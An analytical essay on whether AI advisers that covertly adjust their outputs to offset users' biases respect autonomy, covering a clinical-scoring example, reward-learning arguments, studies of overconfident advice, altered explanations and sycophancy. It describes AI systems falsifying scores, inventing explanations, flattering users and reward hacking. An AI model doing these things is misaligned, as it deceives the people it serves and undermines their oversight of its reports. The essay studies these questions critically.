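# Respecting a user's autonomy when an AI system adjusts to the user's biases

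## Kinds of bias and kinds of adjustment

An AI system that advises people can track how each person responds to its advice. Over many cases it can learn where a person's judgement tends to go wrong, and then change what it shows that person to improve the final decision. It is an open question whether this respects the person's autonomy, which is roughly their control over their own choices. The question arises in hospitals, courts, hiring and child protection, where a program supplies an estimate or a recommendation, a human decides, and the decision usually affects someone else.

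*When Can My AI Lie?* (Swaminathan and Danks, 2023) describes a hypothetical clinical decision support system, which is software that gives clinicians assessments or recommendations about a particular patient. The clinician who uses it has conscious and unconscious racial biases, and because of them some of his patients do not get the care they need. The system has a history of his decisions about similar patients, and it portrays new patients' symptoms as more or less severe than they are so that he orders suitable treatment.

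Suppose that a system rates severity from 0 to 10 and that a clinician should treat patients at 6 or above. The clinician accepts this threshold and tries to apply it, but he unknowingly reads patients of one group as 2 points less ill than they are. If a patient from that group has a true severity of 7 and the system displays 7, the clinician judges the severity to be 5 and doesn't treat the patient. If the system displays 9, he judges it to be 7 and treats the patient.

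On whole-number scores, the bias wrongly leaves only patients at 6 and 7 untreated. A true 8 displayed as 8 still gives the clinician an impression of 6, which is enough for treatment, and a patient at 5 should go untreated anyway. The system could get the patient at 7 treated by displaying 8, but adding the full 2 points also makes the clinician's impression match the true score.

The clinician here is the user, who receives the system's output and makes the decision. The patient is the affected person. The developer designs the system and decides whether it may adjust to its users. Swaminathan and Danks call the patient the "target", which can be confusing because writers on manipulation use that word for the person being influenced, who in this case is the clinician. One person can fill two of these roles. Someone who asks an app how much to save for retirement is both the user and the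 affected person, since they will live on the savings.

### Three things called bias

A bias, in the widest sense, is a systematic departure of someone's judgement from a stated standard. An AI system can adjust to it only if it is systematic, since no system could offset a random slip in advance. The word covers at least three different conditions, each of which could produce the same 2-point gap.

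The clinician might be making an error of reasoning, such as anchoring or framing. In anchoring, an earlier figure pulls a later estimate towards it. For example, a patient seems less ill to a doctor who has first read a low severity score in the referral letter. In framing, the wording of a fact changes its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a "90% survival rate" than one with a "10% fatality rate". Hardly anyone wants to reason like this, and most people who do are failing by their own standards.

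Prejudice, the kind of bias in the running example, differs in that it attaches to a group of people. Swaminathan and Danks include both conscious and unconscious prejudice in their case, but the two differ more than their treatment suggests. A clinician who believes in equal treatment but unknowingly rates one group lower is again failing by his own standards. A clinician who has decided that this group exaggerates its symptoms stands by his false belief, so the standard he violates is his profession's rather than his own.

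A user may also be biased because they want something besides the shared goal. In *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation*, Swaminathan and Danks (2024) describe a doctor who works with a diagnostic system. The pair's general goal is accurate diagnosis, but the doctor also wants the chance to perform novel and interesting surgeries. Swaminathan and Danks suppose that this doctor would judge patients to be sicker than they are, and that an adaptive system would learn to report them as less sick. On the scale above, she treats a 5 as a 7 and operates, so the system displays the 5 as a 3.

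This may not describe her correctly. A surgeon who likes operating might see that the patient is a 5 and be willing to operate at 5. The system would then have no false impression to offset, and displaying a 3 would replace her true belief with a false one. The same would happen to a doctor with a more respectable reason to depart from the threshold, such as one who treats early because he gives more weight to relieving pain than the developer did. Calling his departure a bias assumes that the developer's threshold is right. Swaminathan and Danks do not keep the categories apart either, since their alternative to the surgeon is a doctor who puts the health of one sex before that of the other, which most people would call a prejudice.

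In all of these cases, a record would show a steady gap between the displayed scores and the final decisions, but a reader could not tell the cause from the gap alone.

### Flattery, compensation and the alternatives

Once a system has learned the gap, it can move its output in either direction, depending largely on what it is rewarded for. If the reward is the clinician's approval, the system may do best by displaying a true 7 as 5, the number he already had in mind. This confirms his impression, and the patient goes untreated. Language model researchers call this tendency to flatter the user's view sycophancy. AIhub's *AI and human autonomy* (2020) summarises research at the University of Bristol on a broader family of systems whose reward depends on what their users do, typically a video recommender that tries to maximise clicks. The researchers warn of feedback loops in which such a system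 exploits and reinforces its users' weaknesses.

Compensation, by contrast, means changing the output to offset the user's expected bias, so that the final decision is closer to a goal that someone, usually the developer, has chosen. The system relies on a forecast of the user's bias, which can be wrong. Suppose a patient from the same group has a true score of 5 and the system displays 7. If the clinician takes the score at face value this time, he will treat someone who does not need it.

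Swaminathan and Danks connect the idea with social compensation, psychologists' term for a team member taking on extra work because they believe the others will not do theirs. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but a colleague who stays late to finish someone else's share has not told that person anything false. The psychological studies also looked at compensation that the whole team could see, as Swaminathan and Danks acknowledge, whereas people are less likely to notice an adaptive system's adjustments.

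Flattery and compensation are technically the same operation, in which the system predicts how the user will respond and alters its output accordingly. An objection to doing this without the user's knowledge therefore applies to both, and a defence of compensation has to rest on its goal.

Two other responses to the clinician's bias leave the displayed estimate unchanged. The system can display 7 and prompt him to reconsider, perhaps by showing him his own record. Or the hospital can correct the decision afterwards by having a second clinician review every refusal to treat when the estimate is 6 or above. The clinician knows about the intervention in both cases, but he still makes the final decision after a prompt and loses it under a review. Under covert compensation he still formally makes the final decision, but the system changes the estimate he bases it on without his knowledge.

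Swaminathan and Danks argue that training users until compensation becomes unnecessary would infringe their autonomy in another way, because it would aim to make users' values more like everyone else's. This objection has some force for the surgeon, but much less for a clinician who already accepts the threshold and keeps misapplying it.

### Deception, manipulation and nudging

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Under this definition, an attempt that leaves nobody with a false belief is not deception. Deception does not require a false statement, however. Philosophers call a true remark meant to suggest a falsehood a palter, and the entry's examples include an academic who books a restaurant table as "Dr."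 hoping the staff will take him for a physician.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the most useful definition of manipulation here. It defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing a person's decision-making by targeting and exploiting weak points in how the person decides. An influence is covert when the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying. Persuasion, which offers reasons that a person can weigh, and coercion, which leaves only one option that a rational person could take, differ from manipulation because they normally happen in the open. Under this definition, deception is a special case of manipulation, because planting a false belief is one way to influence someone covertly.

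The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term "nudge" in their 2008 book of that name. A nudge is a feature of how a choice is set up that predictably changes what people do without forbidding anything or changing their economic incentives much. It must also be easy to avoid. Placing fruit at eye level is a nudge, unlike banning junk food. Susser and colleagues think some nudges are manipulative, depending on whether the nudge is hidden and whether it exploits people's weaknesses or is meant to correct them.

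### Five adjustments to the clinician's screen

Take the patient with a true severity of 7 again, and suppose that a developer wants the clinician to treat.

The system can raise the number it reports from 7 to 9. The developer then intends the clinician to believe that the system's estimate is 9 while knowing that it is 7, which is deception on the traditional definition and manipulation on that of Susser and colleagues. The deception is odd because it gives the clinician a false belief about the system's estimate but a true belief about the patient, whereas an honest report would have done the reverse. Raising the number is hardly a nudge, since it changes the information he bases his choice on, not how his options are arranged.

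Alternatively, the system could report every score honestly but list the possible actions next to each patient and, for patients of this group, move "treat" to the top. This is like a cafeteria putting fruit at eye level. Susser and colleagues find the cafeteria plausibly manipulative, because it works outside people's awareness and uses a bias in how they choose. The hospital list looks worse in one respect, because the system fits it to one clinician's weakness, while every cafeteria customer faces the same shelf. Susser and colleagues see this sort of fitting to individuals as part of what makes information technology so well suited to manipulation. Even though nothing on the list is false, it can mislead the clinician if he assumes that the order is the same for all patients and the developer counts on that assumption.

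A changed default is a milder device. When a patient of this group scores 6 or more, the treatment order arrives already ticked, and the clinician has to untick it if he disagrees. Defaults are textbook nudges; Thaler and Sunstein recommend them for retirement saving. Unticking takes one click, and the clinician can see the tick but not that it is there because of his own record. On the account of Susser and colleagues, whether this makes the influence covert depends on whether he notices, or could easily notice, the tick's pull on him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation also reports a different view, on which the manipulator hides an intention and the influence itself may be in plain sight. On that view, a developer who passed the default off as a convenience would be manipulating the clinician even though he can see the tick.

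Highlighting a symptom is harder to classify. Suppose the system displays 7 and puts one true finding, such as breathlessness, in red. The clearest test comes from the philosopher Robert Noggle's account of manipulation as a kind of trickery, which the same entry describes. On this account, manipulating someone means trying to make their mental states fall short of what they should be, and attention falls short when too much of it goes to something of little relevance to the choice. If breathlessness is what makes this patient a 7 and the clinician keeps overlooking it, the red type helps him give it the attention it deserves, so it isn't a trick. If the symptom is alarming but medically minor, the red type misdirects his attention, even though the patient gets the right treatment.

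Finally, the system can display 7 with an open warning that the clinician has tended to rate patients of this group about 2 points too low. This is persuasion, because it gives him a reason that he can examine and reject. It resembles the nutrition label, which Susser and colleagues do not consider manipulative because it encourages people to slow down and reflect. The warning is a prompt to reconsider rather than compensation, since the estimate stays at 7 and the clinician makes up the difference himself. Openness does not fully rule out manipulation, however. The entry on manipulation points out that selecting which true information to present can also be manipulative, and a system would be steering this clinician in that way if it warned him about every patient he undertreats and none that he overtreats.

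### Where the definitions disagree

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer meant to influence the clinician. Suppose instead that nobody did, and that a system trained on patient outcomes learned by trial and error that displaying 9 improves them. On the traditional definition, nobody has deceived the clinician. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deception also includes a broader definition, from the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, that allows for unintentional deception. By that definition, the clinician has been deceived.

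Susser and colleagues also treat intention as part of manipulation. Others have tried to loosen the requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Klenk defines manipulation as negligent influence, in which the influencer does not care whether the method reveals reasons to the person influenced. Another option is to attribute the manipulation to a designer who took too little care to prevent it. Some loosening seems right, because a definition that requires a plan to mislead would exempt systems that learn their adjustments on their own, as adaptive systems can be expected to do. In practice, the intention may soon be there anyway, since a developer who discovers the extra 2 points and leaves them in place intends them from then on.

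The definitions also differ on influence that leads to a good decision. According to the same entry, Jason Hanna holds that manipulation affects a person's deliberation for the worse. It is unclear whether the 9 did that to the clinician's deliberation, because his conclusion now fits the patient but one of his premises is false. Massimo Renzo's definition is stricter, because it counts getting someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason. The clinician has good reason to treat this patient, but he does so because of a score that nobody estimated.

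There is a similar ambiguity in Susser and colleagues' test of whether an influence exploits a weakness or tries to rectify one. The raised number offsets the clinician's prejudice but leaves it unchanged. It relies on another weakness, which is that he trusts the score and can't easily check it. Their paper's model of a rectifying nudge is a label that makes people think, so the raised number probably counts as exploiting a weakness.

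Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation must be covert. Nagging and guilt trips are obvious to their target, yet people commonly call them manipulative, so some philosophers hold that pressure short of coercion is enough. On that view, even the open warning could become manipulative if it reappeared with every patient until the clinician gave in. Whether silence can be deceptive is also disputed. Some writers count preventing a person from acquiring a true belief as deception, which would cover a hospital that never mentions its tailored defaults. Others reply that being ignorant of something is different from having a false belief about it.

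These labels don't establish whether an adjustment is permissible or whether the clinician has lost any autonomy. Susser and colleagues say that manipulation causes a harm that a greater benefit may justify, and few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be the object of manipulation and remain fully autonomous.

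### Unaware users, delegated choices and third parties

The clinician does not know about the adjustment. That may wrong him by itself, though perhaps not if he would have agreed to the adjustment when asked. If he has delegated the choice, for example by telling the system to settle routine cases for him, it is unclear whether he has authorised only the decisions or also a false score on his screen. If he were rating his own symptoms, raising the number would be paternalism, which is interference with his choice for his own good and without his consent. But the patient is the one who is ill and who benefits, so Swaminathan and Danks hold that the framework of paternalism does not straightforwardly apply. That leaves open how far the clinician's claim to govern his own choices extends to a choice whose consequences fall on the patient.

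## How a system comes to compensate for its user

A common way of training such a system can produce a rule that turns the clinician's 7 into a 9, without anyone writing it. Swaminathan and Danks offer a short proof that it will do so when the false number leads to better decisions.

The training method is reinforcement learning. A system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. For the clinician's system, an action is showing a number on the screen, and a situation consists of the patient's condition and the way this clinician responds to numbers. Suppose the developer rewards the joint outcome, giving the system 1 point when the clinician makes the right decision and 0 when he doesn't.

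### Why honest reports stop being the best policy

An ideal clinician would read every score correctly. When the system displays a true 7 as 7, he treats the patient and the system earns its point. The same goes for every other patient, so no policy can earn more than honest reporting.

The biased clinician sends that patient home when shown a 7, so displaying 7 earns 0, while displaying 9 would earn 1. Honest reporting is therefore no longer the best policy, because a policy that reports honestly except for patients like this one earns more.

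Let R(user, display) be the reward. Swaminathan and Danks note that the user's bias makes the team do worse, so R(biased, honest) < R(ideal, honest). They then suppose that some other display does better with the actual user, so R(biased, honest) < R(biased, other). Only the second inequality supports the conclusion that the system will compensate. A clinician who never looks at the screen also makes the team do worse, but no displayed number would change his decisions, so a false one would not raise the reward. Swaminathan and Danks call compensation inevitable in the heading of their proof, but the proof holds only if some false display earns more reward with this user than the honest one.

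Honest reporting is only one of several best policies with the ideal clinician. A system that displayed 10 for everyone who needs treatment and 0 for everyone else would also earn its point every time, and it would continue to do so with the biased clinician. A reward for outcomes never favours honesty as such, so a system's honest reporting to a user with good judgement is weak evidence that it would report honestly to anyone else.

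### What the proof assumes

To compensate through its reports, the system has to be free to vary them. If the software copies the estimate straight to the screen, the system can compensate only through whatever else it controls, such as the order of the patient list. It also needs to recognise the clinician, or at least see how he responds to this group of patients, since otherwise it can only learn an adjustment that suits the average user. And it needs to find out whether decisions were right, which is hard when a patient he sends home never returns to the hospital.

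For their proof, Swaminathan and Danks also assume, in a footnote, that the display in one case has no effect on the next. A clinician who noticed that cases scored 9 tend to look like 7s would break this assumption, because he might start to discount the scores further. A system that planned ahead would have to weigh that risk against the benefit to the current patient.

The developer can remove the incentive by making the reward minus the square of the difference between the displayed score and the system's own estimate. The reward then reaches its maximum of 0 only when the system displays its estimate. The clinician's response doesn't appear in this formula, so anticipating it can't increase the reward. However, the patient at 7 goes untreated unless someone deals with the bias in another way.

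This works only if the developer compares the display with something the clinician cannot affect. If the hospital instead scored the system on whether the patients it rated as severely ill later got worse, treatment would change that outcome, and the system could again raise its score by steering the clinician.

A developer might also combine the two rewards, giving 1 point for a right decision and subtracting c points for each point of difference between the display and the estimate. To get a patient treated, the system has to display at least 8. For a patient at 7, displaying 8 loses c points, so the system exaggerates if c is below 1. For a patient at 6, it loses 2c points, so the system exaggerates only if c is below 0.5. If c is 0.7, the system gets the patient at 7 treated, but it displays 6 for the patient at 6, who goes untreated. A moderate penalty for inaccuracy thus leads to fewer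 and smaller falsehoods. To get full honesty, the developer has to make the penalty for any falsehood outweigh the reward for the right decision it would produce.

Swaminathan and Danks consider another solution, in which the system infers what the user wants and adopts that as its goal. A system that did this perfectly would have no reason to compensate, but they expect the inference to be partial and noisy, so some compensation would remain. A worse problem in the clinician's case is that a system that inferred his goals from his decisions could mistake his error for a goal and help him undertreat.

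Most of the evidence that Swaminathan and Danks cite for their claim is not about compensation. In one experiment, by Paul Christiano and colleagues, people judged whether a simulated hand had grasped a ball, and the system learned to hover the hand in front of the ball so that it appeared to be grasping it. CICERO, Meta's system for the strategy game Diplomacy, lied to its allies to win. In both cases the system gained at the expense of the people it misled. These examples show that training can produce false signals, but compensation is stranger because it can arise even when the system and the user have exactly the same goal.

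### A simulation and a signalling game

In *Bias Mitigation via Compensation in Multi-agent Systems*, a master's thesis that Danks supervised, Swaminathan (2024) tried to produce compensation in a simulation with a shared reward. One program, the sender, has a hidden number and sends a signal. Another, the receiver, receives the signal and outputs a number. Both earn 1 point if the two numbers add up to 10 and lose 1 point otherwise. If the hidden number is 7, for example, the receiver should output 3. The programs start by choosing at random and learn from the rewards.

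In the control condition, both programs learn throughout. In the other condition, Swaminathan imitates anchoring by stopping the receiver's learning after the first 20% of rounds, so its early habits persist. The mean success rate was 97.18% with the unbiased receiver and 77.66% with the anchored one, with a range of 61% to 87% for the anchored pairs. In the last 1,000 cases, success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Most of the anchored pairs' failures seem to have occurred while the sender was still looking for signals that worked.

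The sender's signal matched its hidden number in 87.79% of cases with the unbiased receiver and 79.64% with the anchored one. Swaminathan takes this as evidence that the sender learns to misreport to an anchored partner. The difference is in the expected direction, but her reported odds ratio of infinity must be wrong, because it would require one of the conditions to contain no matches or no mismatches. The odds of a match were about 7.2 to 1 with the unbiased receiver and 3.9 to 1 with the anchored one, which gives a ratio of about 1.84.

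The mismatches also need not be deception. Swaminathan writes that with an unbiased partner the sender learns simply to report its number, but even then about 12% of the signals did not match. Random exploration early in training must account for some of these. But the reward depends only on the hidden number and the answer, so a sender that always signalled 4 for a hidden 7 would do just as well once the receiver had learned to answer 3 to a 4. Such a pair has a private code, and neither misleads the other. The simulation supports the modest claim that a learner will fit its signals to a partner who has stopped learning. The anchored receiver also has no steady lean in one direction, like the clinician's 2 points, that the sender could offset.

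The thesis then models the interaction as a signalling game, and Swaminathan and Danks repeat the model in an appendix. The AI system is honest with probability 0.6 and deceptive with probability 0.4. It either shows unfiltered data or gives a recommendation. The user sees which it does, without knowing its type, and heeds or ignores it. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Swaminathan looks for one in which both types of system sometimes show data and sometimes give a recommendation.

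A player mixes two options in equilibrium only if both have the same expected payoff. Let x be the probability that the user heeds data and y the probability that he heeds a recommendation. With the payoffs that Swaminathan chose, the options are equally good for the honest type when 1.5x + 0.1y = 0.2 and for the deceptive type when 0.8x + 0.3y = 0.5. The solution is x = 1/37 and y = 59/37, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. The claimed equilibrium therefore doesn't exist, and the results derived from it don't hold, including the finding that the honest type recommends in 117 cases out of 118 and the deceptive type in 44 out of 59.

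The same payoffs allow an equilibrium in which both types show the data and the user acts on it. The honest type then receives 2 and the deceptive type 1, and neither could get more than 0.7 by recommending. In another equilibrium, both types recommend and the user ignores everything, because he assumes that any system showing raw data is deceptive. So the game does not establish Swaminathan's conclusion that systems prefer recommending. It also does not model a biased user, so even a valid solution would have been little evidence about compensation. The reason to expect compensation is the reward derivation, which does not depend on the simulation or the game.

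### Overstating the system's confidence

The derivation assumes that a false display can improve a person's decisions. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) reports one of the first tests of this with real people. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Vodrahalli and colleagues started with roughly calibrated advice and deliberately made it overconfident.

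The participants chose between two answers to questions such as which of two periods a painting came from, which of two American cities a photograph showed, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, or which income level a person in census data had. Each participant moved a pointer along a scale between the answers to show both their choice and how sure they were. The advice then appeared as a mark on the same scale, and they could move the pointer again. The "AI" advice was the average answer of an earlier group of people, which the researchers used as a stand-in for a model's.

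In the first round of data, 246 participants changed their answers after advice only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore modelled advice-taking in two stages. One small neural network predicts whether a person will move the pointer, and another predicts how far they will move it if they do. Both networks use the person's initial answer, the advice and personal details such as age and education. The researchers then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would make the predicted final answers most accurate.

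The change follows a simple formula. Let p be the system's real confidence in the answer it recommends, and let L be its log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The displayed confidence is

1 / (1 + e^−(αL + β)),

where α and β are numbers that the researchers fit to the data and that cannot be negative. With α = 1 and β = 0, the display is honest. As an illustration, take α = 1 and β = 1. A real confidence of 0.60 has log-odds of about 0.41, which become 1.41, and the participant sees about 0.80. A real 0.90 becomes about 0.96. The recommended answer never changes, but even advice that is barely better than a coin toss now appears with a confidence of at least 0.73. The fitted β was large, which suggests that people did little with advice unless it looked fairly sure of itself.

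For the main experiment, Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 new participants in the United States for each of the four tasks and randomly gave them honest or overconfident advice. Overconfident advice increased both accuracy and confidence in the correct answer on nearly all tasks. The gains were larger for paintings and cities, where the advice was right about 90% and 87% of the time, than for sarcasm and income, where it was right 78% of the time. The researchers then applied the same formula, without refitting it, to 50 people per task in the United Kingdom. With overconfident advice, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. In the combined American and British data, the improvement in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

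A further American experiment with 100 people helps to explain the effect. On the painting task, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 79.2% with honest advice and from 69.9% to 82.7% with the overconfident version. A third group saw the same high confidence on every question, however sure the system was, and improved from 70.3% to 81.5%. After the researchers adjusted for people's initial answers, this crude version raised accuracy about as much as the fitted formula. The participants seem to have benefited mainly from being pushed towards advice that was better than their own judgement, and less from learning how sure the system was.

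That benefit depends on the advice being right more often than the user. In the study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, the advice outperformed the typical participant on all four tasks. The study did not test experts such as clinicians, who may overrule a system because they have information it lacks. Overconfidence also makes wrong advice more persuasive. The study's model predicted that people were most likely to change their answers when the advice was confidently wrong.

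Everyone in a group saw the same transformation, so the experiments tested compensation for a common tendency to underuse advice, not for a particular person's bias. Vodrahalli and colleagues discuss the individual case in theory, imagining someone who follows advice only when its confidence exceeds their own by at least 0.1. The best display raises the confidence just enough to clear that margin, but leaves it unchanged when the advice is close to a coin toss, because persuading the person would then do more harm than good. The researchers write that with perfect knowledge of how an individual uses advice, one could correct for that person's biases exactly. But they warn that their methods are not yet suitable for practical use and acknowledge that the AI in their experiments can mislead the user.

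### Changing the reasons behind a recommendation

A system can steer people by changing the explanation for its recommendation while leaving the recommendation and its confidence the same. Li and Yin (2024) altered explanations in this way in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Systems that sort people or texts into categories often give each feature a score showing how much it counted for or against the result. For example, a prediction that someone earns over $50,000 might come with a high score for education and a negative one for working hours. LIME and SHAP are two standard methods for calculating these scores.

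Li and Yin used four tasks: predicting a person's income, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, judging whether a text was politically biased, and judging whether a text was toxic. They first collected decisions from 272 people and trained a neural network for each task to predict what someone would decide after seeing the case, the recommendation and the explanation. The networks predicted between 65% and 79% of decisions correctly.

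They then chose the decision they wanted people to make in each case. A program started with random scores as the explanation and adjusted them step by step until the network predicted that a person would make the chosen decision. The scores had to add up to something that still supported the AI's recommendation, but they did not have to reflect how the AI had reached it, and the program had no access to the AI model. If the clinician's screen worked like this, the severity score of 7 would be the AI's real estimate, but the reasons printed under it would be invented.

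Li and Yin used this procedure for both a helpful and a harmful purpose, with different target decisions. In the helpful version, the target came from a method that combines the AI's recommendation with people's independent judgements and usually does better than either alone. So the altered explanations encouraged people to accept the AI's advice when it was probably right and reject it when it was probably wrong. Compared with LIME and SHAP explanations, they significantly improved accuracy in predicting income, predicting reoffending and detecting political bias. They made no significant difference to judgements of toxicity, where people with ordinary explanations were already over 80% accurate. Li and Yin recruited the people who saw the helpful explanations in a separate round, so this comparison relies on statistical adjustment for differences between the groups.

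In the harmful version, Li and Yin set discriminatory targets. They tried to make people predict high incomes for men and low incomes for women, and predict that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. They also tried to make people judge the texts biased if they leaned Democratic but not if they leaned Republican, and toxic if the victim was white but not if the victim was black.

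They measured the effect by comparing error rates between groups. In the reoffending task, a false positive is a prediction that someone will reoffend when they do not. The altered explanations significantly increased the unfairness of false positives in the income and reoffending tasks, and the increase for toxicity was close to significant. For political bias, they significantly increased the unfairness of false negatives, which are biased texts that people judged unbiased. All participants in a task saw the same AI predictions, so the difference came from the explanations.

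Participants did not seem to notice either version. Li and Yin found no significant differences between altered and ordinary explanations in participants' ratings of transparency, usefulness, comprehensibility, agreement with their own reasoning, satisfaction or trust in the AI. They conclude that people generally fail to detect the manipulation. This goes somewhat beyond the data, because each participant saw only one kind of explanation and the survey asked for impressions of quality. Someone who knew that explanations can be altered and looked for signs of it might do better. Still, users of a real system are in much the same position as these participants, since they rarely see the explanation they would otherwise have received.

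### Systems that agree with their users

There is now substantial evidence on the opposite adjustment, sycophancy, in language models. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 11 models endorse what their users have done or plan to do. On general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The researchers also selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. They also endorsed 47% of a further set of statements about lying, forging signatures and other harmful conduct.

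The models varied widely. On the Reddit posts, Gemini sided with the author 18% of the time and Qwen 79%, according to The Decoder's press article on the study, *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) state in a preprint that the tests date from March to August 2025, so the percentages may not hold for the models in use in late 2026.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to test how such agreement affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. Those who read the agreeable reply rated themselves 62% and 43% more "in the right" than the other participants, and were 28% and 21% less willing to apologise or otherwise put things right. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict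 from their own lives with a model over eight turns. The agreeable model made them 25% more sure that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. These judgements did not differ significantly with the warmth of the reply's tone or with whether participants were told it came from an AI or a person.

Cheng and colleagues report in the preprint that, in the live experiment, they instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. There was no neutral version, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect of agreement by including the effect of the second model's disapproval. The agreeable model also wasn't learning about individual users. It took everyone's side because it was instructed to, whereas the clinician's system would have to learn which impression he already had before it could confirm it.

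However, the incentive is the same as in the reward derivation, with approval in place of outcomes. The Decoder reports that participants rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. If a developer trains a model on ratings like these, the model earns more reward for agreeing than for telling an unwelcome truth. This appears to have happened at OpenAI in 2025, when the company withdrew a GPT-4o update for being too sycophantic and admitted it had relied too heavily on short-term user feedback.

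Many participants described the agreeable model as objective, fair or honest, about as often as participants described the critical model that way. In the experiment that varied the supposed source of the reply, people who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected by its agreement. A clinician's impression that his system is impartial would therefore be poor evidence that it isn't adjusting to him.

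## What autonomy is and whether a bias belongs to it

Whether compensating for a user's bias infringes their autonomy depends partly on whether the bias belongs to the self that ought to be in charge. Offsetting a bias looks like overruling the user if it is part of who they are, but more like help if it merely gets in their way.

Philosophers use "autonomy" to mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) lists four meanings from Joel Feinberg: the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, a personal ideal, and a set of rights that express a person's sovereignty over themselves. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, distinguish the features that make someone an autonomous agent from the right to have others treat them as one. They hold that a person needs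 the general capacities for autonomy to have this right, but keeps it even when a particular choice is not fully autonomous. A user may therefore still have a claim against interference when bias makes their choice less autonomous.

The clinician's decisions affect patients, who have claims of their own. A simpler case is a savings app whose users decide only for themselves. The app estimates how much each user must pay in every month to keep their present standard of living after they retire. The estimate is £400 for both Ana and Ben, and both choose to pay £300. Each takes about £100 off any figure they see, because they care more about enjoying the coming month than about enjoying old age. Neither has noticed this. If Ana found out, she would disown the habit, since she wants the retirement that £400 would pay for. Ben would stand by it and say that money is worth more to him while he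 is young enough to enjoy it. His habit is a bias only by the app's standard, and one could argue that it is a value instead.

A compensating app would display £500 to both of them, and both would pay £400.

### Endorsing one's own motives

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as spend £100. A second-order volition is a wish for a particular first-order desire to move you to act. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. Frankfurt writes, in a passage that appears in Pomona College's course notes, that such an addict can meaningfully call the craving "a force other than his own". On this account, an action is fully someone's own when it comes from a desire they want to act on.

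Ana is not quite in the addict's position, because he knows about his craving, while she has never noticed her bias and so can't have an attitude to it. With respect to this bias, she is closer to what Frankfurt calls a wanton, a creature with no preference about which of its desires it acts on. To treat the bias as alien to her, we have to ask what she would think of it if she knew. On that hypothetical version of the test, her choice of £300 is not fully her own, but Ben's is. Compensating for the bias would bring Ana's savings into line with the desire she wants to act on and move Ben's away from the one he wants to act on.

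Gerald Dworkin's *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) leads to a different result. Dworkin defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. People have this capacity if they can raise the question, whatever answer they give. Ana and Ben have it equally, and they equally lack the information they need to apply it to this habit. Telling them about the habit would help both of them, while displaying £500 would not. Displaying £500 also breaches Dworkin's requirement of procedural independence, which is that deception and manipulation must not distort a person's reflection.

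The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two standard objections to endorsement accounts. One is that "identifying" with a desire is ambiguous. If it only means acknowledging the desire as one's own, an addict can identify with his craving. If it means approving of the desire, then people's faults are never really theirs, even though we hold people responsible for them. Ana might well say that cutting corners on her savings is typical of her and still wish she didn't.

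The other objection is a regress. Ben's approval of his habit may be no more authentic than the habit. His remark about enjoying money while he is young could be a rationalization of the same impatience. To rule this out, he would have to endorse his endorsement, then endorse that, and so on. Another problem with Frankfurt's account is that an addict who is glad of his craving seems to act as autonomously as anyone. Bonicalzi and colleagues also raise this problem, but they raise it about the unwilling addict, who Frankfurt says does not act autonomously.

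### How the motive came about

John Christman, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, tried to stop the regress by looking at a desire's history. In a 1991 paper, he proposed that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. Their lack of resistance must not result from self-deception or anything that inhibits reflection. In later work, he asks instead whether the person would feel alienated from the trait after reflecting on how they acquired it.

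Under this test, Ben's endorsement of his attitude is no longer enough to establish his autonomy. Suppose he watched inflation destroy his parents' savings and concluded that saving is foolish. He might reflect on that history and find his attitude reasonable. Suppose instead that a lender spent years targeting him with advertisements about living for today. He might still like his attitude but object to how he acquired it, in which case he is not autonomous with respect to it.

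Enoch, in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, proposes a related test: a preference is non-autonomous if an injustice played an appropriate role in causing it. Suppose Ben stopped caring about retirement because employers discriminated against him until he gave up hope of a pension. Under this test, his preference is non-autonomous even if he firmly stands by it. That would not by itself permit an app to override him. If anything, someone already wronged in this way has a stronger complaint against further hidden influence.

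Ana's bias, by contrast, is a common human tendency to favour the present, and nobody instilled it in her. It fails Christman's test only because she would have resisted it if she had seen it develop.

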